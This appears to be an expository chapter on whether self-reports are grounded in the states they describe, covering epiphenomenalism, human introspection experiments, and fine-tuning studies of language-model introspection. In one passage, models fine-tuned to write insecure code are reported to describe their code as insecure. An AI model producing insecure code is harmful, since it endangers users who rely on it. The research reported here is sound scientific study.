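Epiphenomenalists about consciousness accept what Kim concluded about qualia, that brain processes produce experiences, which have no effects of their own. In 1874 T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the work of the engine without contributing to it. Many who hold the view today think that the laws of nature connecting brain activity with experience could have been different. It then makes sense to imagine a person who is physically identical to the woman but feels nothing. Philosophers call this imaginary person a zombie. No experimenter could produce one, but epiphenomenalists think it would do everything that she does.

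According to epiphenomenalism, experiences cause nothing, including what people say about them. Suppose someone has toothache and says, "My tooth hurts." If the pain causes nothing, it does not cause the remark, or even the belief that they are in pain, and they would have believed and said the same thing without it. Critics conclude that, if epiphenomenalism were true, nobody could know that they have experiences, and epiphenomenalists would have no grounds for claiming that experiences exist and cause nothing.

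William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, answers that one brain process causes both the experience and the report. The diagram is a fork, in which U is the brain activity that her bad tooth sets off:

```
U → S    (the pain)
U → R    (the remark)
```

Her remark is then true, and not by luck, because the activity that produces it also produces pain. Frank Jackson used a similar comparison in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) to defend our knowledge of other minds. If *The Times* reports that Spurs won, that is excellent evidence that *The Telegraph* does too, because both sent someone to the match, even though neither copies the other. The friend in Goldman's example who knows in advance about Monday's trip is in the same position.

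This reply rebuts the claim that we can know only about things that affect us, but it does less to explain how we know that the fork is there. Anyone who doubts the link between the newspapers can buy both and compare them. We can't compare the two branches this way with experience, because any comparison the woman makes is another brain process, which her zombie twin would also go through. The fork also leaves unexplained what seems a fortunate coincidence, that the actual laws pair complaints about tooth decay with something that hurts. If experiences affect nothing, a law that paired tooth decay with delight would have left everyone's behaviour as it is, including their complaints.

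David Chalmers addresses this problem in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He calls what a person thinks or says about her own experience a "phenomenal judgement", and he accepts that we could explain all such judgements physically, without mentioning experience. His zombie twin therefore judges himself conscious, and is wrong. Chalmers does not rely on a shared cause to justify his own judgement, because even a reliable link could have failed this time, and he thinks that a person in pain can be certain that she is. On his view, having the experience is itself her evidence, and she needs no causal connection to it. That may explain what justifies her judgement. But the experience makes no difference to what she says, so a listener still has to rely on the experience and the report having a common cause.

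### How much an uncaused report can prove

The strength of a report as evidence for a state depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report with the state divided by its probability without the state. If the report R replaces the action A in the 0.9/0.1 fork from the crash-story example, U still occurs half of the time, and S and R each have probability 0.9 with U and 0.1 without it. As with the bookings, R then has probability 0.82 with S and 0.18 without it, a ratio of about 4.6. The report is therefore evidence for S even though S does not cause it. After hearing R, a listener who began by giving S a probability of 50% should raise it to 82%, while one who began at 1% should raise it to only about 4.4%.

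In a chain, U → S → R, by contrast, the state does cause the report, and R has probability 0.82 with S and 0.18 without it. The reports in the two cases are equally good evidence of S until the link between U and S changes or the listener learns about U.

| Situation | Ratio if U causes the report (fork) | Ratio if S causes the report (chain) |
|---|---|---|
| U makes S probable (0.9 with U, 0.1 without) | 0.82 / 0.18 = 4.6 | 4.6 |
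| The link weakens (0.6 with U, 0.4 without) | 0.58 / 0.42 = 1.4 | 4.6 |
| The link breaks (0.5 with or without U) | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 4.6 |
| The link is intact, but the listener already knows that U occurred | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 | 4.6 |

A ratio of 1 means that the report is equally probable either way, so it should not change anyone's mind. When the link in the fork breaks, the woman makes her remark as often as before, so a listener who hears only her reports cannot tell that they have become uninformative.

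If an exceptionless law led from U to S, and S never occurred without U, the report would have probability 0.9 with S and 0.1 without it. This would give the epiphenomenalist a ratio of 9, better than any in the table, but it assumes that the law exists. She makes her remark half of the time whether the law holds or she is a zombie, so the remark has a ratio of 1 on the question of whether she ever feels anything. On the epiphenomenalist's account, her reports can show when she is in pain if we assume that she has pains, but they are no evidence for that assumption.

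### When a machine says it is conscious

Some people concerned with the welfare of AI systems argue that a self-report, such as a language model's "I am conscious", counts as evidence only if the process behind it is sensitive to the conscious state, so that the report is much more probable with the state than without it. This connection can fail in people, as with Hilary Putnam's imagined super-Spartans, who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it, so their silence is not evidence that they feel none. With a language model, the usual worry is instead that training would produce the report even if there were no experience. The model has learned from text by people who describe their inner lives, its developers may have given it a character to play, and further training may have rewarded certain answers. If that training rewarded denials, "I am not conscious" would be just as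 uninformative.

In the table's terms, U is the training, which we already know happened. If the training alone produces the report, the ratio is 1, whether or not the model has experiences. It would be a strange coincidence if people had all come to talk about experiences without having any. We don't need such a coincidence to explain why the model talks about them, because it learned to do so from people.

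The proposed remedy is to trace what inside the network causes the report, and give more weight to reports whose origins are more likely to track consciousness. Its supporters say this requires only the assumption that some origins are better than others, not a complete theory of consciousness. That is reasonable for discarding bad evidence. For example, if a researcher finds that the model repeats a stock phrase whatever else is happening in the network, she can ignore it.

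But supporters also say the aim is to find out whether consciousness itself causes the reports, which requires more than showing that the reports are sensitive to it. The fork with a ratio of 4.6 shows that a report can be sensitive to a state that plays no part in causing it. Baumgartner's objection also applies. A researcher can overwrite an activation and see the report change, but it would change in the same way whether the activation realised an experience that helped to cause the report, produced an experience that had no effect on it, or had nothing to do with experience. Discarding reports with bad origins lowers the probability that a machine without experiences would pass the test. The probability that a conscious machine would pass remains unknown, because nobody knows which states of a network, if any, would make it conscious.

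## Human reports of intentions and reasons

Epiphenomenalists deny that experiences have any effects. Psychologists have tested the narrower idea that the conscious thought of doing something may not cause a person to do it. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, compare this to the third-variable problem in statistics. An unconscious process (U) might both give a woman the thought of booking a train (S) and make her book one (A). The causal diagram would then be the fork S ← U → A, but she would feel as if her thought had led her to act.

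Wegner and Wheatley propose that this feeling is an inference, much like the judgement that one billiard ball has moved another. It depends on three conditions:

- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the act. They guess that the limit is somewhere between 3 seconds, when the mind tends to wander, and 30 seconds, when an unrehearsed thought fades from memory.
- Consistency: the thought matches the act.
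- Exclusivity: the person sees no other likely cause, such as someone else's influence or a habit of her own. People who know that they eat crisps compulsively may feel less that they chose to finish the bag.

A thought that does not cause the act can meet all three conditions. U can produce the thought slightly before the act. The thought matches the act because both come from U, and the woman sees no other cause because U is unconscious.

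### Feeling responsible for someone else's action

Wegner and Wheatley tested the priority condition on 51 undergraduates. Each sat opposite an accomplice posing as another student. The two rested their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a pointer around a picture of about 50 toys. Every 30 seconds or so, music in their headphones told them to stop. They then rated each stop on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

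The student also heard a word on each trial, often the name of a toy in the picture, such as "swan". On four trials the accomplice followed secret instructions to steer the pointer to a particular toy and stop there. The student heard that toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

The average rating for these forced stops was 52, close to the 56 that students gave when the accomplice let them choose where to stop. Ratings were higher if the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than if it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether the words alone drew the students towards the toys. When the students were free to choose, they stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named. If the word named something not in the picture, the distance was 7.83 centimetres, which is not significantly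 different.

The data are limited because the accomplice often failed to force the stop. This left only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each interval, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four. The students were also moving the board themselves, so a middling rating for a joint action was not clearly a mistake. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* replicated a related effect, in which people feel some control over another person's actions after thinking matching thoughts, but it did not repeat the pointer experiment.

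People can also make the opposite mistake. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments by Wegner and Fuller in which students tried to sense the muscle movements of a partner whose fingers lay on top of theirs. The students heard easy questions, which they thought the partner could also hear, and pressed "yes" or "no" on the partner's behalf. The partner heard nothing. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly, but gave the partner 37% of the credit for the answers.

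People can therefore feel that they caused an action when they did not. Wegner and Wheatley draw a much stronger conclusion, that the real causes of human action are unconscious. The pointer experiment cannot support this conclusion, because someone else caused the stop, so the experiment doesn't show what causes a stop when a person acts alone. Wegner and Wheatley do accept that real and apparent causes probably match some of the time. Knoblich and Repp (2009) find their account a bit too pessimistic about whether the mind has mechanisms that accurately register what a person has caused.

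### Libet's experiment and the order of events

In Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, researchers could record the upstream cause. Participants watched a spot circling a clock face and made a small movement whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Meanwhile, scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow voltage change that precedes voluntary movements. According to *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016), the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement and the reported intention came about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous act before the person is aware of any decision.

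Suppose U is the brain activity, S the conscious intention, and A the movement. The events then occur in the same order (U, S, A) in both the chain (U → S → A) and the fork (S ← U → A). If the reported times are right, the result counts against the idea that a conscious intention starts the process. It leaves open whether the intention is a necessary step on the way to the movement.

Brain stimulation has not settled this either. Wegner and Wheatley cite a 1992 experiment by Brasil-Neto and colleagues, who applied magnetic pulses to the motor area of the brain while people chose which index finger to move. The pulses made people favour the finger on the opposite side of the body, especially when they responded quickly, but people still felt that the choice was theirs. The pulse may have caused the intention and the movement separately, as in a fork, or it may have changed the intention, which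 then moved the finger. Wegner and Wheatley point out that the experimenters did not describe in detail how they assessed the feeling of choice.

The reported times are doubtful because events after the movement can change them. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, 200 milliseconds after people had moved, Lau and colleagues stimulated a brain area involved in preparing movements, and people reported an earlier intention. Banks and Isham played a tone between 5 and 60 milliseconds after a button press to make the press seem later than it was, and this also affected when people said they had intended to press. Neither the stimulation nor the tone could have changed an intention that had already occurred, so the reports must partly be reconstructions.

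The start of the readiness potential is also hard to determine. The potential is small compared with other brain activity, so researchers usually average many trials to see it. *Lost in time* (2015) describes a replication in which one method of finding the start reversed the order for one participant, placing the intention before the potential. The paper argues that averages cannot support claims about whether the potential causes the intention.

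### Whether the signal and the intention vary together

If the brain activity behind the readiness potential causes the intention, an early potential should generally go with an early intention. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer tested this in 1999 by dividing trials according to whether participants reported early or late awareness of the intention. They found no such relationship, and the potential tended to start later on trials with early awareness.

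Haggard and Eimer did find such a relationship for another signal, the lateralised readiness potential. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* explains that researchers calculate this by comparing the readiness potential on the two sides of the head, which shows how much more active the motor area is for the moving hand than for the other hand. Haggard and Eimer asked people to choose which hand to move, so the start of this signal could mark when the brain began preparing one hand rather than the other. The signal began earlier on trials with early awareness, which suggested that the processes behind it might cause the awareness.

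The finding came from only eight people. Schlegel, Alexander and Sinnott-Armstrong (2013), in *Barking up the wrong free*, point out that it depended largely on two of them and would have been non-significant if either one had been left out. They failed to replicate it with a larger group and several variations of the analysis.

Even a successful replication would not have shown whether intentions cause movements, because the brain signal and the intention would vary together in both the chain and the fork.

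Aaron Schurger has questioned whether the start of the readiness potential marks an event. On his account, brain activity drifts up and down at random, with each value close to the one before it, and a movement begins when the activity crosses a threshold. If a researcher lines up many recordings at the moment of crossing and averages the activity before it, the average rises gradually towards the threshold, because activity that is about to cross has usually been fairly high for a while. Nothing in particular happened when the rise began. The researcher produced the pattern by selecting stretches of activity according to how they ended, much as the radio station produced a correlation by selecting which listeners to put on air.

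If Schurger is right, the brain doesn't make an unconscious decision half a second before the movement. But the drifting activity could still be a common cause of the movement and the awareness of being about to move. Another account also fits. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, acknowledge a criticism that a steady rise, with a slope that varies randomly between trials, would explain the same average shape and waiting times.

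Gavenas and colleagues interrupted people instead of using the clock. Twenty-four students pressed a key whenever they liked after waiting about three seconds. On roughly half of the trials, they heard a tone before they pressed, which meant they should not press. They then said whether they had already been preparing to. Sometimes they pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone, presumably because it was too late to stop. The main analysis covered the 20 students with a visible readiness potential. When they did not press after the tone, the early potential before it was unrelated to whether they reported preparing.

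Earlier studies with interruptions had found a relationship, and Gavenas and colleagues could reproduce something like it by counting failures to stop as reports of preparing. They therefore suspect that the earlier results came from people who were just about to move. Their computer models suggest that people can consult the drifting activity when a tone prompts them to, even though its early rise does not mark the beginning of an intention.

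Estimates of when an intention begins depend greatly on the method. *Action fluency and conscious intention* interrupted people as they typed words and estimated that they were aware of intending to type the next word about 1.3 seconds in advance, compared with 0.2 seconds in Libet's experiment. The tasks differ, and the intentions may differ too. But an intention 1.3 seconds before the action would come well before Libet's potential, which began 0.55 seconds before the action.

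### Reasons that anyone could have given

A person can be right about what she intended but wrong about why she intended it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and explain those judgements using general ideas about what usually causes what.

In their best-known demonstration, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position when asked for a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

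This shows that the shoppers did not know about an upstream cause. It is less clear that they were wrong about their own states. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers may hold off choosing the first items they see in favour of later ones. Perhaps a shopper who reached the last pair really did have the impression that it was softer, chose it because of that impression, and said so:

```
U (position)  →  S (impression of softness)  →  A (choice)
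                 S                           →  R ("it's softer")
```

Her report would then be grounded in the impression, even though the stockings were no softer and she did not know what caused the impression. It is equally possible that position influenced her choice directly and she made up the softness afterwards. The researchers could not distinguish these explanations because they varied only U and did not measure S separately.

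In another experiment, Nisbett and Bellows compared participants with observers. Students read a job application and rated the applicant on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The researchers varied several facts about her, including whether she was attractive, had good grades, or had spilled coffee during an interview. The students then said how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Observers who had not read the application estimated how such facts would influence someone's ratings.

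The students and the observers gave nearly the same answers. Their answers did not match the actual effects well for most qualities, but they did for intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent.

The observers could not introspect on the students' judgements, so they must have relied on a theory about how people judge others. If the students had introspected, their answers should have differed from the observers' and been more accurate. The simplest explanation is that both groups used the same theory, which they had picked up from their culture. This theory is then a common cause of both sets of answers, and would produce the same answers whatever had happened in a particular student's mind. A report based on a theory is not grounded, though it can still be accurate, as the ratings of intelligence show.

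Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that group effects cannot show what an individual could access. Each student had seen only one version of the application, and the effect of a fact was the difference between the average ratings of groups that had seen different versions. A student could not have learned by introspection how other people would rate a different applicant.

Averages can also hide real influences. Suppose that hearing about the spilled coffee makes 50 students like the applicant two points more, because it makes her seem human, and makes 50 others like her two points less. All 100 would be right to say that the coffee had influenced them, but the average effect is zero, so comparing their reports with it would count them all as wrong. About a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right even if position had made no difference, so some of those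 who denied its influence may have been correct, though nobody can tell which ones.

Smith and Miller also objected that the theory was hard to refute. If an accurate report shows only that the speaker had a correct theory, no report could count as evidence of introspection. They had a good case on both points, but they did not show that the students had special access. To show that, researchers would have to measure what influenced each person and then test whether she knew it better than an observer did.

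### Explaining a choice that one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a more direct test in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

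People noticed the switch at the time on only about 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. Most of the others explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. One man who had picked a woman without earrings said he liked earrings. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

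The trick changes what people believe they chose without changing the original choice or its causes. Since the explanations changed too, they must depend at least partly on the apparent choice. This resembles the case of the woman who infers from her ticket that she must have been anxious, except that here someone has swapped the ticket. The man's liking for earrings could not have been why he picked a face without them.

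This doesn't show that people always explain themselves this way. Johansson and colleagues found that explanations of switched and unswitched choices were similar in emotion, detail and certainty, which suggests that the same process produced both. But an invented explanation can sound like a remembered one even if different processes produced them. Most of the choices were also unimportant, so people may have had little to remember. Some people noticed the switch, so they must have retained something of the original choice.

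A later version of the experiment used a brain-computer interface, a device that translates brain activity into a result on a screen. People's reports of their intentions drew on both internal evidence and the feedback they received. Such reports are partly grounded, because the internal state contributes to them, but false feedback can still mislead the person. Goldman's table with a fifth leg is a fair comparison if either source alone would have been enough to produce the report.

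### Knowing what mattered in a choice

Recent experiments suggest that people are much better informed about how they make choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave each participant 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic for the homes. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: relying on a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature they considered, or noting which option was better on a feature without considering by how much.

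The researchers estimated each person's real weights and method from that person's choices. This answers Smith and Miller, because it compares a person's report with her own pattern of choices rather than a group average. It also corrects what Morris and colleagues consider a fault in research from the 1970s and 1980s, the assumption that everybody weighs all the features and adds them up, which only 40% of their participants did.

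| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported their overall method correctly (about 17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with her estimated ones. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their guesses averaged 0.44. Individuals' accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate.

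The researchers also recruited observers, showed each one all of one participant's choices, and paid them for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' for the homes in the first column and 0.25 lower for the films. So the participants were not merely applying a shared theory or inferring their weights from choices that anyone could see. The results may differ from Nisbett and Bellows's partly because people disagree about what matters in a home, so a theory about people in general helps little in predicting one person's weights.

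These results show that participants' reports were accurate and that participants knew something the observers did not, but they do not establish grounding. A participant might have believed for years that she hates small homes. Like the anxious flyer's trait, that belief could be U, shaping both the weights behind her choices and what she later says about them. She would then describe the weights more accurately than an observer who knew nothing about her belief, even if the weights had no effect on her report.

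Morris and colleagues accept that their study does not rule this out, but think it unlikely to explain everything. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although they would have had more chance to form such beliefs. Observers from a similar background to the participant did no better either. This evidence is indirect, because a belief about oneself need not depend on one's background or experience of renting.

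Like Atkinson and colleagues' test of a language model, the method measures a standing disposition, so it does not show whether someone knows why she chose one particular home. Participants may also have done better because they were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, and because a table of nine named features gave them the vocabulary for an answer.

Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that could provide a stronger test of introspection. It would use subtle visual cues, which can change how much weight people give to a feature in ways they would find hard to predict. If people then reported the new weights correctly, neither their old beliefs about themselves nor a shared theory would explain it. The cue would have to be subtle enough that people did not guess its purpose and adjust their reports to match, because that would be causal bypassing. People might also notice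 that they had started choosing homes with better kitchens and infer the new weight from that. The experiment would therefore still need observers who saw the same choices, to show how much of the change a person could work out without introspection.

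## Fine-tuning as a shared cause of a model's behaviour and its self-description

Morris and colleagues could only study preferences people already had. With a language model, a researcher can create a preference by fine-tuning and then ask the model about it. If the model describes the new preference correctly, its earlier training alone cannot have supplied the answer. But the fine-tuning may have produced the preference and the description separately.

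Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on thousands of choices between a small certain prize and an even chance of a large one, always approving the gamble. Training adjusts the weights to make approved answers more probable, which gives the model a disposition to gamble. It may also give the model a stored statement like "I take risks", even if no example contains those words. The text from which the model first learned language describes many people who gamble and often calls them risk-takers, so an adjustment that makes a gambler's choices more probable may also make a gambler's self-description more probable.

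```
U (fine-tuning)  →  S (disposition to gamble)  →  A (risky choices)
U (fine-tuning)  →  stored statement           →  R ("I take risks")
```

The model's self-description is accurate but not grounded in the disposition it describes. If later training removed the disposition to take risks but left the self-description unchanged, the model would still call itself a risk-taker while choosing the certain prize. The anxious flyer who has learned over the years what to say about herself is in the same position.

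### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned some models to choose risky options and others to choose safe ones. The training examples did not label any option as risky, yet the first group described themselves as risk-seeking and the second as cautious. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also said that their code was insecure.

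Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In one example question, they asked the model whether it prefers risk or safety and required a one-word answer. In another, they told the model that fine-tuning had given it a particular way of choosing between lotteries, and asked which way. In a third, they asked for a number from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

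Betley and colleagues did not claim to know why the model's descriptions matched its behaviour. The model might introspect when it answers, or the match might come from "a common cause (two different effects of the same training data)". *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests how a common cause could produce the match. The original training text may already have linked unsafe code with remarks about writing dangerous code, so that learning to produce the code also brings out the remarks.

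The general problem is causal bypassing. A researcher makes some change, I, that should alter a state, and then checks whether the report changes to match. Two diagrams predict that it will:

```
Intended:    I → S → R
Bypassing:   I → S    and    I → R
```

In the second diagram, the change reaches the report without passing through the state, which violates Woodward's third condition with R in place of A. Fine-tuning is especially prone to this problem because it can change a huge number of weights at once, and nothing limits the changes to the disposition. Comparing the model with an untrained one doesn't distinguish the two diagrams, since fine-tuning affects the report in both. Training some models to gamble and others to play safe doesn't distinguish them either, because each kind of training could store a matching statement.

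The difference matters most for kinds of decisions that the training did not cover, where a stored statement such as "I take risks" may be wrong.

### One direction with two effects

Researchers have since examined what this fine-tuning changes inside the model. They used low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that they train while leaving the original weights alone. In the simplest version, rank 1, the adapter turns a layer's ordinary output Wx into

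```
Wx + c × (q · x) × p
```

where x is the layer's input, W its original weights, c a constant, and p and q lists of numbers learned in training. The term q · x is a single number, so the adapter always pushes the activations along the direction p. Only the size and sign of the push depend on the input.

Bozoukov and colleagues put one such adapter in a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and trained it on risky choices. The model then described itself as risk-seeking in every answer in their test. A model with much larger adapters in all its layers did the same. Adding one fixed vector to the activations had the same effect.

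Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already found that richer adapters behave in almost the same way. Their adapter could push the model's activations in up to 64 independent directions, but nearly all the pushes lay along one line, both on training examples and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. When they trained a single vector on the choices alone, the model also described its attitude to risk correctly. For a model trained to avoid risk, the words most closely aligned with the push included "cautious" and words for reduction in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet".

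Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had an internal representation of the concept, which several later processes use. On this account, fine-tuning pushes the activations towards that representation, and this changes both the model's choices and its self-descriptions. Training therefore doesn't need to store a separate statement about the model.

Whether such a report is grounded depends on what the push represents. If it represents the disposition to take risks, S causes both A and R. If it represents only the concept of risk, the model may answer "risk" because that word has become more probable, whoever the question is about. Asking for a number gives some protection against this, but a better check would be to ask the altered model about other people's attitudes to risk. If it described everyone as risk-seeking, its description of itself would be weak evidence of its own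 disposition.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the directions for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated in one type of model. A vector from one task produced the right self-description for the other only 10% to 22% of the time. So fine-tuning did not add a general "self-awareness" direction. The model might still have a general process for reading many directions, which these comparisons would not detect.

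### Preferences that nobody could guess

Risk-taking is a familiar trait with an established vocabulary, but Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that no stereotype would predict. They invented 100 buyers, each making a different kind of purchase. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

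The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each buyer. The examples never mentioned the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each buyer, from which the researchers estimated the weights the models were using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models ten times per buyer how heavily they were weighting each feature, and averaged the answers.

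The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers asked the models the same questions without fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

| Rival explanation of the accurate reports | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Common sense about what buyers want | The weights were random, and the untrained models' reports barely matched them |
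| Repeating weights stated in the examples | The examples contained only choices |
| Inferring the weights from choices in the same conversation | The models made choices and reports in separate conversations |
| Fine-tuning stored descriptions separately | None from this experiment |

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may also have given the models a disposition to report the weights correctly without introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes this as stored self-knowledge, as opposed to monitoring a process while it runs. This explanation is harder to believe here than for risk-taking, because ordinary text contains no ready-made description of someone who gives ceiling height a weight of −70. It is still possible, because a network that can extract five weights from 50 choices might store them in more than one form.

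The use of fictional buyers also makes it less clear that the model's answers are "self-reports". The model may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and used this fact both to choose for him and to answer questions about him. Its report would then be grounded in whatever guides its choices, but it would describe Macbeth's tastes much as an estate agent might describe a client's.

### When accurate choices come before accurate reports

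Atkinson and colleagues used the same task on open models, whose weights they could inspect and change. They trained adapters on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, but in this comparison only the largest could report its new preferences with any accuracy. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models' reports correlated negatively with their choices, and nobody has fully explained why.

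In an earlier saved version of the largest model, the weights behind the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but with the reported weights at only 0.25. In a later version from the same training run, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model's reports had improved much more than its choices, although its training contained no reports.

This delay counts against the simplest form of bypassing, in which each example teaches a way of choosing and a matching statement together. It doesn't rule out a version in which the statement takes longer to learn. The delay also doesn't always occur. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, either the two measures rose together or the reports stayed inaccurate.

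The earlier version also had some information about its preferences. When the researchers let the Qwen model write out reasoning before it answered, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The model might have used the reasoning to retrieve its preferences, or it might have written out some imagined choices and inferred the weights from them.

To find where the two versions stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another. The later version's performance changed five or six layers earlier in the 64-layer network than the earlier version's did. This may explain the delay. Information moves forward through the layers, so if the process that puts preferences into words happens in the middle of the network, a preference that the adapter adds further on cannot affect that process, though it can still affect the choice.

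They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which did not report its preferences accurately after they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate. Training only later layers left the accuracy near or below zero, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights. With the same kind of training example in each case, accuracy depended on which layers could store what the model learned. This is consistent with the model basing its reports on the stored preference, though a separately stored statement about that preference might also have to be early in the network to affect the reports.

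### Comparing the causes of choices and reports

If one stored preference drives both the choice and the report, the same parts of the network should matter to both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, a quick way of estimating what many separate activation patches would show. They turned the whole adapter up in seven steps from off to fully on. At each step, they calculated how sensitive the output was to a small change in each component's contribution, and averaged the results:

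```
score  ≈  average over steps of (component's contribution × output's sensitivity to it)
```

Each model has one list of scores for choices and another for reports. The cosine similarity between the lists is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated.

For this test, the researchers trained a small extra adapter on each of the two saved versions of the 32-billion-parameter model to choose for one new buyer. They repeated this for many buyers and kept 32 pairs. Both models in a pair had seen the same examples and chose well, but the correlation between choices and reports was above 0.9 for one and below 0.3 for the other. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. For choices, layer 38 mattered most in the accurate reporters and layer 49 in the inaccurate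 ones.

Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened, using cross-task patching. They ranked the extra adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched off all but the highest-ranked, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

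Shared components are evidence of grounding because they make it harder to change the preference without changing the report. If fine-tuning had stored a separate self-description in other components, keeping only the components that matter for choices would have removed it. But a single matrix contains many numbers, so it could store the preference and the self-description separately. Switching that matrix on would then restore both, and the intervention would affect the report without acting through the preference.

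Another weakness of the design is that every accurate reporter was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so the longer training could be a common cause of accurate reports and shared components. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 100 buyers within the earlier version alone. They call the result "a sign of life": buyers whose preferences the model reported more accurately tended to have more similar scores, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

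The scores also cannot classify a single model reliably. Among the accurate reporters, the standard deviation was 0.26, so a model one standard deviation below their average would score 0.08, the same as the average for the inaccurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence of accurate reporting and a low score as weak evidence against it. They suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but ungrounded. Without an independent measure of grounding, it is equally possible that the reports are grounded and the score failed to detect it.

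Even a grounded report in these experiments is about a disposition. The model is shown two options and asked how heavily it weighted each feature "while making your decision", but it hasn't stated a decision in that conversation. It made its earlier choices in other conversations, and only the weights carry over from those, not the activations behind the choices. Keeping the conversations separate therefore also prevents the report from being about the state that produced any one choice.

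### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

Another approach is to leave the state unchanged and compare how well the model and an outside observer can describe it. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact better than another model with the same outside information and comparable resources. The observers in Morris and colleagues' study provided the same kind of comparison.

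In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions about how they would respond to a hypothetical prompt, such as what the second character of the response would be. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did, even after those models had trained on the same facts about that behaviour. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have some privileged access to themselves.

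They also recognised that a model could do this by self-simulation, computing its response without writing it down and then picking out the second character. The report would depend on something inside the model, but only on the response it was about to give. It would not explain why the model was going to give that response.

Song and colleagues raise a different doubt, that the other models may have done worse because they were different models rather than because they lacked an inside view. If a model's opinions about language and its use of language both come from the text it learned from, its opinions will fit its own usage better than they fit the usage of a model trained on different text. The shared training is U, and the apparent advantage requires no causal path from the usage to the opinions.

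To control for this, Song and colleagues tested 21 open models. Some were nearly identical, and a few differed only in the random numbers their training started from. For pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability. They then asked each model questions such as which was the better English sentence. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

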